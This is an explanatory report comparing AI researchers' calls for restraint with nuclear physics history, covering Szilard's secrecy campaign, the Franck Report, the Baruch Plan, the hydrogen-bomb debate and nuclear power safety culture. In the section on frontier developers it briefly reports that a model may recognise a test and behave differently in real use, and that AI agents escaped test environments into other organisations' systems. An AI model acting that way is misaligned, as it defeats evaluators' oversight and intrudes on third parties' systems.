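# How the AI field responds to risk compared with other sciences, and what a nuclear-style safety culture would require

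## The question and the two nuclear histories behind it

Several times since the 1930s, scientists have concluded that their own research could cause great harm and have issued calls for restraint, asking colleagues or governments to limit the work, delay it, keep it secret or stop it. Physicists made such calls over nuclear fission, and biologists over splicing genes from different organisms. Since 2023, many AI researchers have made them over the most powerful AI systems. People who compare the three fields want to know whether the AI field has responded to danger worse than physics and biology did, and whether AI companies could adopt the habits and institutions that nuclear power stations use to prevent accidents.

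According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. The word "nuclear" is confusing because it covers two histories, one of weapons and one of power stations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American power stations. People often mention these ideas together, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) did in a single sentence, but the two bodies deal with very different problems.

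### Three separate claims

People who appeal to these precedents may be claiming that other sciences responded to danger with restraint, that the AI field has not, or that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry. They often make all three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence.

The best-known statement about other sciences comes from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, more than 30,000 by the institute's count, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. This report calls such a temporary halt a moratorium. "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects," the signatories wrote, and a note lists human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new abilities)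 and eugenics. The list includes nothing nuclear, but the internet executive Chehadé (2024) did include nuclear energy, alongside DNA research and the internet, in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*.

Historians are less sure. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, examines early nuclear secrecy, gene splicing in the 1970s and the polygraph. It concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient, and that in none of these cases did scientists alone decide how society would govern the technology. It is well documented that some scientists asked for restraint, but much harder to show that their requests brought it about.

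The AI field is usually accused of hearing the warning and speeding up. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* cites Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter and then launched an AI company. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, described a "broken" company culture that moves from one launch to the next without enough care. But an article in Scientific American recalls that in 2018 Google employees, including Meredith Whittaker, pressed the company into dropping Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI in drone surveillance and targeting. The article compares this to the refusal of Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, to work on military uses of her discovery. How one judges the AI field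 therefore depends partly on whether one counts statements, individual refusals or actual halts.

The advice to copy the nuclear industry is about power stations. David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy, gives it in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), as does Bhardwaj in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. They admire the industry's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that make an organisation put safety before output when the two conflict. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, warns against treating such a culture as a component that a company can install. According to the paper, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, for instance whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one, but people still have to take those actions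 themselves.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Even if the physicists of 1939 achieved nothing by their appeals, the power industry might still be an excellent model, because according to Victor it reformed itself out of fear that one bad operator would ruin public confidence in all of them, not because of scientists' scruples. Biologists might also have set a fine example of restraint that gives no guidance on how to run a plant, or an AI laboratory, from day to day.

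### Weapons programmes and power stations

| Year | Weapons programmes | Power stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Experiments in Germany give the first sign of nuclear fission | |
| 1939 | Leo Szilard urges fellow physicists to withhold fission results; a letter signed by Albert Einstein alerts President Roosevelt to the bomb | |
| 1942 | The Manhattan Project takes control of Allied research | |
| 1945 | Szilard and about 70 colleagues petition against using the bomb before Japan has had the chance to surrender; the US bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | |
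| 1946 | The US proposes international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan), which the Soviet Union rejects | |
| 1954 | | The US amends its Atomic Energy Act to bring private firms into nuclear power |
| 1957 | States create the IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear material | The IAEA also promotes civil nuclear power and issues safety standards |
| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes into force | |
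| 1979 | | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania; US operators found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| 1986 | | Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine |

In the weapons history, scientists tried to persuade first one another and then a state to hold back, though they did not always ask for restraint. Posner (2026) points out in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the 1939 letter encouraged Roosevelt to build a bomb before Germany could. Szilard was behind both that letter and the 1945 petition, by which time the decision lay with officials. *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, republished by Homeland Security News Wire, notes that international cooperation on non-proliferation became possible only many years after the Baruch Plan, following a run of security incidents and near misses (events that could have caused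 serious harm but did not).

In the power-station history, the main actors were companies that wanted to keep running their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident they set up INPO, through which experts from each firm inspect the other firms' plants. In a Los Angeles Times article, Victor credits INPO with nearly five decades of gains in both safety and economic performance. He discloses that he sits on its advisory board, so his praise needs support from elsewhere. The companies created INPO only after an accident, and some people in AI seem to expect the same sequence. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the chief executive of one AI company told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate. The account is second-hand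 and the executive is unnamed, but Russell says he has heard similar things from other chief executives.

Separating the two histories also answers the common objection that states developed nuclear technology whereas private companies develop AI. That is true of the bomb but much less true of American nuclear power stations in 1979, whose commercial operators competed for capital and answered to shareholders, yet still opened their plants to one another.

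### What can go wrong in a reactor

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Physicists describe it by *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. One fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation after it. The power holds steady when *k* equals 1, and the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1. When *k* is 2, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ fissions, which a bomb reaches in roughly a microsecond.

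A power station keeps *k* at 1. Its reactor core holds uranium fuel in metal tubes. Control rods absorb neutrons, and in most designs water carries the heat away to make steam. The fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a nuclear bomb. The danger to people nearby comes from the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel and the heat that can release it.

Dropping in the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is still six or seven per cent of the reactor's full power, or around 200 megawatts for a large reactor. If cooling water fails to reach the fuel, the tubes holding it overheat and burst, and the fuel begins to melt. When the water escapes through a leak or an open valve, engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. Most reactors sit inside a containment,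 a thick, sealed building of concrete and steel meant to hold in whatever the core releases.

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and drained water from the reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. At Chernobyl the chain reaction itself ran out of control and the reactor, which had no comparable containment building, exploded.

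### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. This takes thousands of chips and often lasts months. Developers do not program the resulting abilities line by line. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions, complete long tasks and refuse certain requests. Alignment is researchers' term for the aim of making a system's behaviour match what people intend.

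Testing comes next, though it partly overlaps with the previous stage. Staff and outside specialists check what the model can do, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon, and how it behaves when given tools and some freedom. Robinson warns that a model may recognise a test, behave well for it and act differently in real use. The company then releases the model, either by running it on its own machines and selling access, which it can later withdraw, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

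AI models can be dangerous even before they are released. Engadget links Robinson's concerns to recent incidents in which AI agents, models that act on a computer by themselves, escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. People who call for restraint can therefore focus on different stages. The 2023 signatories wanted to halt training, while Robinson wants slower planning and more layers of protection before a release.

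*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares AI development to the history of reactor design. According to the paper, early reactors had inherent weaknesses that engineers controlled with added safety devices; after Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail in exceptional circumstances, research turned to reactors that are safe by design. By this reasoning, developers who train a model first and align it afterwards are repeating the early mistake. The parallel is useful but somewhat oversimplified, because at Three Mile Island the emergency cooling was available and operators reduced it, which was a failure of operation more than of design.

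### Five questions for comparing responses

When comparing how fields respond to risk, it helps to ask the same questions about each: who recognised the hazard, who spoke about it, what they asked for, what stopped, and which institutions followed.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* includes two small cases in which fields responded to risk very differently. In 1999 press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create black holes and destroy the Earth. The concern came from the public, and the laboratory's director convened a committee of physicists in response. They argued, among other things, that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. Work continued, and the collider started up the next year. In the other case, people inside the field raised the alarm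 about deliberately sending messages to possible extraterrestrials. From about 2006 the writer David Brin and others asked for a conference on the risks. An international committee drafted principles in 2007, but they were never adopted. In 2015 a group of 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages, but another transmission went out in 2017.

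Who recognised a hazard and who spoke about it are separate questions, because insiders sometimes know and keep quiet. Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but the public learned of this only many years later. What people asked for also differs from what stopped more often than popular accounts suggest. Szilard's 1939 appeal concerned publication, and laboratories continued their experiments, so it should not be counted as a halt to research.

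AI Impacts found a call for a moratorium in three of its five cases: gene splicing, messages to extraterrestrials and AI. Only the biologists observed one, though the article covers AI only up to late 2023. The five cases are those one writer could find, not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Still, they count against the simple claim that scientists generally hold back.

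### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has reviewed how scholars use nuclear history when they write about governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations for AI, and works that only proposed stretching existing treaties to cover particular AI applications. That left 43, which she sorted by the problem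 they address:

- The early development and governance of a transformative technology. These studies concentrate on the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of international control.
- International security and strategy. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would discourage any state from racing alone to superintelligence.
- International institutions and agreements. An "IAEA for AI" is the recurring idea here, and most of the works that examine it also stress its limits.
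- Domestic safety regulation. Here the models are nuclear power, aviation and similar industries, with their regulators, liability rules and incident reports.

Power stations matter chiefly to the work on domestic regulation, which Hatz describes as relatively new and quite optimistic. Most scholarship on the "nuclear analogy" is therefore about bombs and treaties, and the work relevant to whether an AI laboratory could run like a well-managed nuclear plant is newer.

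Critics argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different for any of this to guide policy, as the title of AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes clear. Hatz accepts that AI is software, changes fast, and is led by private firms, and that the world has no agreement on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. But she mainly finds that the comparison is still useful to authors. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry precisely, and cautionary lessons, including that a policy which worked for uranium will not work for code. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority.

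This is a fair reason to study nuclear history but a weak reason to imitate it. If both similarities and differences count as lessons, the analogy will almost always seem useful. The selection rules add to this effect, because a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found no advice for AI would not be among the 43. However, some of the supposed differences oversimplify the nuclear side. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, whereas critics say that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none.

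Hatz also collects warnings about method from the works themselves. Ord (2022) observes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that history offers no direct counterfactuals. We can't see, for example, how the 1940s would have gone without the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years 1944 to 1951 in *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, caution that they examined a single case and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz's own concern is that AI moves so quickly that the period of nuclear history most relevant to it may change before a study of that period is published. Nuclear power stations provide far more operating experience than the bomb does, but they have also had few severe accidents.

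The Baruch Plan shows why it is hard to draw lessons from a single case. By Hatz's account, Zaidi and Dafoe trace its failure to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different advice. If the plan failed because of secrecy, AI negotiators should share more, and if it failed because of its terms, they should offer their rivals a better deal. With only one case, researchers cannot test whether removing any one cause would have changed the Soviet answer.

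## Kinds of restraint, and what the atomic physicists obtained

Between 1939 and 1963 scientists made many calls for restraint over nuclear weapons. The calls were of five kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by what would still go on if everyone agreed.

- **Withholding publication.** The experiments continue, but only a chosen group learns the results.
- **Personal refusal.** One scientist leaves or declines to join, and the others carry on.
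- **Limits on use.** The weapon exists, and the request concerns when, how or whether anyone may use it.
- **Transfer to outside control.** The work may continue, but someone other than the people now running it decides what happens.
- **A halt to development.** Nobody builds the weapon, for a time or for good.

A person can want one of these kinds of restraint and oppose another. In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret while urging the US government to speed it up.

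| Kind | Request | Made to | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding publication | 1939: share fission results only among friendly laboratories | Physicists and journals in four countries | Columbia University delayed its papers for a few weeks; a Paris team published and the plan collapsed |
| Withholding publication | 1940: submit fission papers to a committee before printing | American journals and physicists | Journals stopped printing sensitive results |
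| Refusal | 1944: Joseph Rotblat asks to leave Los Alamos | His superiors | He left; the work went on |
| Limits on use | June 1945: demonstrate the bomb before using it (Franck Report) | The Secretary of War | Nothing |
| Limits on use | July 1945: give Japan detailed terms and a chance to surrender first (Szilard's petition) | President Truman | Nothing; it never reached him |
| Outside control | 1946: give an international body all dangerous nuclear work | The US government, then the United Nations | Washington proposed a revised version; Moscow refused |
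| Halt to development | 1949: do not build the hydrogen bomb | The Atomic Energy Commission and Truman | Truman ordered the work to continue |
| Halt to one activity | 1957–58: stop nuclear tests | All governments | A moratorium from 1958 to 1961, then a treaty in 1963 that still allowed underground tests |

### The secrecy campaign of 1939

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what he did next from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He had also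 patented the idea, and they suspected that he wanted money.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

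The fact worth hiding was the number of neutrons each fission releases, because *k* cannot exceed it. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had an estimate of about two, close to the true value of 2.5. They mailed their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

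On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the only other team doing the same experiment. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but editors would delay printing them while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret would be kept but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

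Joliot-Curie refused. His team had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases some neutrons. Szilard had written to him in February, but the letter said that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. They also had substantial reasons:

- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, not from Fermi or Bohr.
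- If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.
- Manuscripts passing around four countries would hardly stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.
- An American news agency had, by mistake, credited the Washington group with the same discovery, so the secret appeared to be out.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. By then Columbia had also gone ahead and published.

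Weart judged that the plan came "within an inch of success", which seems generous. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another, once they knew of fission. Other laboratories could have measured the neutrons for themselves, so perfect cooperation might have delayed them by months, which could still have mattered in 1939.

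### How American physicists came to censor themselves

Szilard next asked the government's uranium committee to deal with secrecy. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established reputations. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied by suggesting that the scientists censor themselves.

They were already doing so, one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor, though he later admitted that he had also used them as leverage, threatening to publish unless the government acted. He persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element usable as nuclear fuel. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide a measurement showing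 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but the head of the Columbia department sided with Szilard.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published a paper on the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a division of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send fission papers to his committee before printing. The members read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and passed the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and a note of thanks.

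Within weeks, according to Weart, Breit's committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, although no official took part. The discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* the following winter, and Bernstein, in *Secrets*, notes that the details did not appear until after the war. Breit's scheme protected authors' claims in the same way as the 1939 plan, but Breit made his request as a member of an established scientific body, while German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

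### What the secrecy achieved

Weart's main evidence that secrecy mattered is the carbon measurement. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, rejected it, and relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway, a supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his carbon measurement, the Germans might have noticed their mistake and the war might have gone differently. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate value for graphite, a form of carbon, in the same American journal in 1940. The Germans appear not to have noticed, so publishing a result does not ensure that a rival will read it or see why it matters.

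Katja Grace, who later founded AI Impacts, studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), cautions that nobody had independently checked her conclusions. Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions but finds that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His efforts to restrict publication were more successful, and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. In practice this may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also doubts that the Einstein letter to Roosevelt later caused the American programme to speed up. Hatz reads her as concluding that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success.

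Ord is more sceptical about keeping secrets once a large project exists. Soviet agents obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the American and British work, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The secrecy itself also revealed information. Soviet scientists inferred that America was working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped appearing in the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, and censors removed a sentence about a technical problem in reactors from a later edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and concluded from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

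Ord concludes from these leaks that even an AI company with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, might lose key ideas within two months to two years. He argues that a company should therefore not plan to build a powerful system first and use its lead to make the system safe. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union was the only power to spy so successfully and had unusual help from ideological sympathisers. His evidence is fairly consistent with Weart's, because the Manhattan Project had to hide an industry from an ally with agents inside the project, which was harder than hiding a few measurements, as the physicists did in 1940, from people who were not looking for them.

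### Rotblat's departure

Many scientists joined the Allied projects because they feared a German bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were the first to calculate that a few pounds of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Frisch later said he carried on because some German had very probably had the same idea. By late 1944 this reason had largely disappeared. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue, given that Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

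In a 1985 essay, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The story depends on Rotblat's memory, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. When Rotblat learned at the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for Moscow. His superior, James Chadwick, asked him not to discuss his motives, and they agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

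Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and because he kept quiet about his reasons, it could not persuade anyone else. Ord cites estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part in the American work, but a few would have been much harder to replace. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, so a refusal by any of them might have caused a real delay. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others believed it would save American lives or feared for their careers.

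### Limits on use: report, poll and petition

In 1941 Roosevelt decided to keep nuclear policy within a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it. Ord regards this as a serious mistake. The restriction left scientists who wanted to influence the use of the bomb in 1945 with almost no official way to do so.

The most active group was at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose main work on reactors was largely finished. Seven of its scientists, including Szilard and chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report to the Secretary of War on 11 June 1945. The Franck Report argued against a surprise attack on Japan, mainly on political grounds. Other countries knew the basic science, so the American monopoly would last only a few years, after which the United States would need an international agreement for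 its own safety. A surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement depended on. The group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, had already recommended on 1 June that the military use the bomb without warning. It asked its scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton to consider a demonstration. The panel answered, "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (reproduced in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). They admitted that their colleagues disagreed, and they claimed no special competence in political or military questions. Most of the scientists expected that using the bomb would set a precedent for using it again, while Teller argued that the horror might make a later nuclear war less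 likely.

In July Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to find out what the staff thought. His memorandum, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), records 150 votes on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
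| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of it, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Ptak says about 250 people received the question. Daniels reports a turnout of around two-thirds, excluding two units he did not poll. He dates the vote to "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely, since Ptak also places the vote before the first nuclear test on 16 July.

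Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* complains that someone manipulated these figures to suggest that 87 per cent of the scientists favored some sort of military use. The first three options do add up to 87 per cent, and all of them allow for full use in the end. But 83 per cent chose an option that included a demonstration, and only 15 per cent wanted the bomb used as the military thought best. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base, and some officials could have regarded Hiroshima as such a demonstration. The poll therefore shows that most of these scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender, but not that they opposed using the bomb.

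Szilard's petition to Truman, dated 17 July, was more specific. It asked the President not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. It also asked him to weigh his moral responsibility, including the danger of starting an arms race. Ord counts 70 signatures, including Szilard's, while Atomic Archive counts 88. Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos.

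Ord attributes the petition's failure to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who opposed it. Atomic Archive's account, in which Groves held the petition and the poll until 1 August and then had them filed away, is more convincing, because Byrnes was in Germany with Truman for most of that time. Byrnes had already met Szilard in May and, by Szilard's account, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Truman joined a public demand for Japan's surrender on 26 July, but, as Ord points out, the declaration insisted on unconditional surrender and did not mention a new weapon. According to Ord, the petition mainly affected the scientists behind it, by encouraging Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of those who had signed.

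Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's study of why these scientists had so little influence. Langosco accepts that people who want influence must understand the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced by the stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect a decision. The events of July 1945 fit the weaker claim well. The petitioners wrote to a president who was abroad, through a chain of command run by the general whose project they wanted to restrain.

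### Outside control

In 1944 Bohr had directly urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. But that September the two leaders initialled a note rejecting the idea and calling for inquiries into Bohr, so Roosevelt's support cannot have been very firm.

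After the war scientists had more success in Washington. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the American programme. Control did pass to civilians, although the commission went on making bombs.

The international proposal was much more ambitious. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Homeland Security News Wire describes as largely Oppenheimer's work, recommended that an international authority own and run the dangerous facilities, leaving states with safer activities such as research. The report argued that if states ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to detect small diversions of material from thousands of legitimate operations while relying on governments that had reasons to deceive them. International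 ownership would make inspection simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying the weapons before agreeing on controls. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no effect without Soviet consent.

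Scientists had thus persuaded their government to offer, at least formally, to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. They could not make the offer acceptable to Stalin, whose bomb programme was already under way. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes like this can attract broad support when people face an existential danger, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". The offer is therefore weak evidence of how far Washington would have gone to carry it out.

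### The hydrogen bomb

During the war nobody in charge seriously considered halting development, except briefly when physicists calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The clearest request for a halt came in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Teller, Lawrence and others wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion heats hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. Because designers could keep adding fuel, the bomb's power had no obvious upper limit. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion.

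In their report of 30 October, the eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, although they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. They also recommended producing more nuclear material and developing smaller fission weapons, so they were not opposing nuclear arms in general.

They disagreed on how firm the American commitment should be. The majority of six, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States never to build such a weapon. They argued that its destructive power went far beyond any military target and could make it a weapon of genocide, and that America could set an example of limits on war by declining to build it. They thought the American stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one anyway.

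Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light". The majority's proposal depended on American restraint alone, but Fermi and Rabi linked that restraint to a pledge not to develop the weapon. They wanted the President to invite other nations, including the Soviet Union, to join it. The pledge would not need inspectors in every laboratory, because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

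Supporters of the bomb replied that Stalin would build one whatever America did. The Atomic Energy Commission sided with its advisers by three votes to two, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted to go ahead. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on all types of nuclear weapon would continue, including the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Ord dates the Soviet equivalent to 1953, but notes that this device got most of its power from fission and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955.

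Historians still disagree about whether the advice could have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that America could have waited safely, because its fission weapons would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet test. Sakharov's evidence weakens the case for setting an example, but it doesn't weaken York's argument, which did not rely on Soviet goodwill.

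Unlike the Chicago petitioners, the advisers were officially asked for their opinion, had access to secret information and received a reply from the President, but their advice was still rejected. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would add nothing to the explosion, and by Ord's figures it was three times as powerful as predicted. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, visibly harming people who had nothing to do with nuclear testing. The boat's radio operator died that September.

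Researchers then showed that milder exposure was much more widespread. Strontium-90, a product of fission, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's bones. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born during the years of testing.

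In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. He delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, a number that later passed 11,000. Officials and some scientists, including Teller, answered that fallout added very little to natural radiation. Both sides could cite correct figures. If harm is proportional to dose even at very low levels, a tiny extra risk spread over three billion people still causes many thousands of illnesses. Neither side could test that assumption directly at the time.

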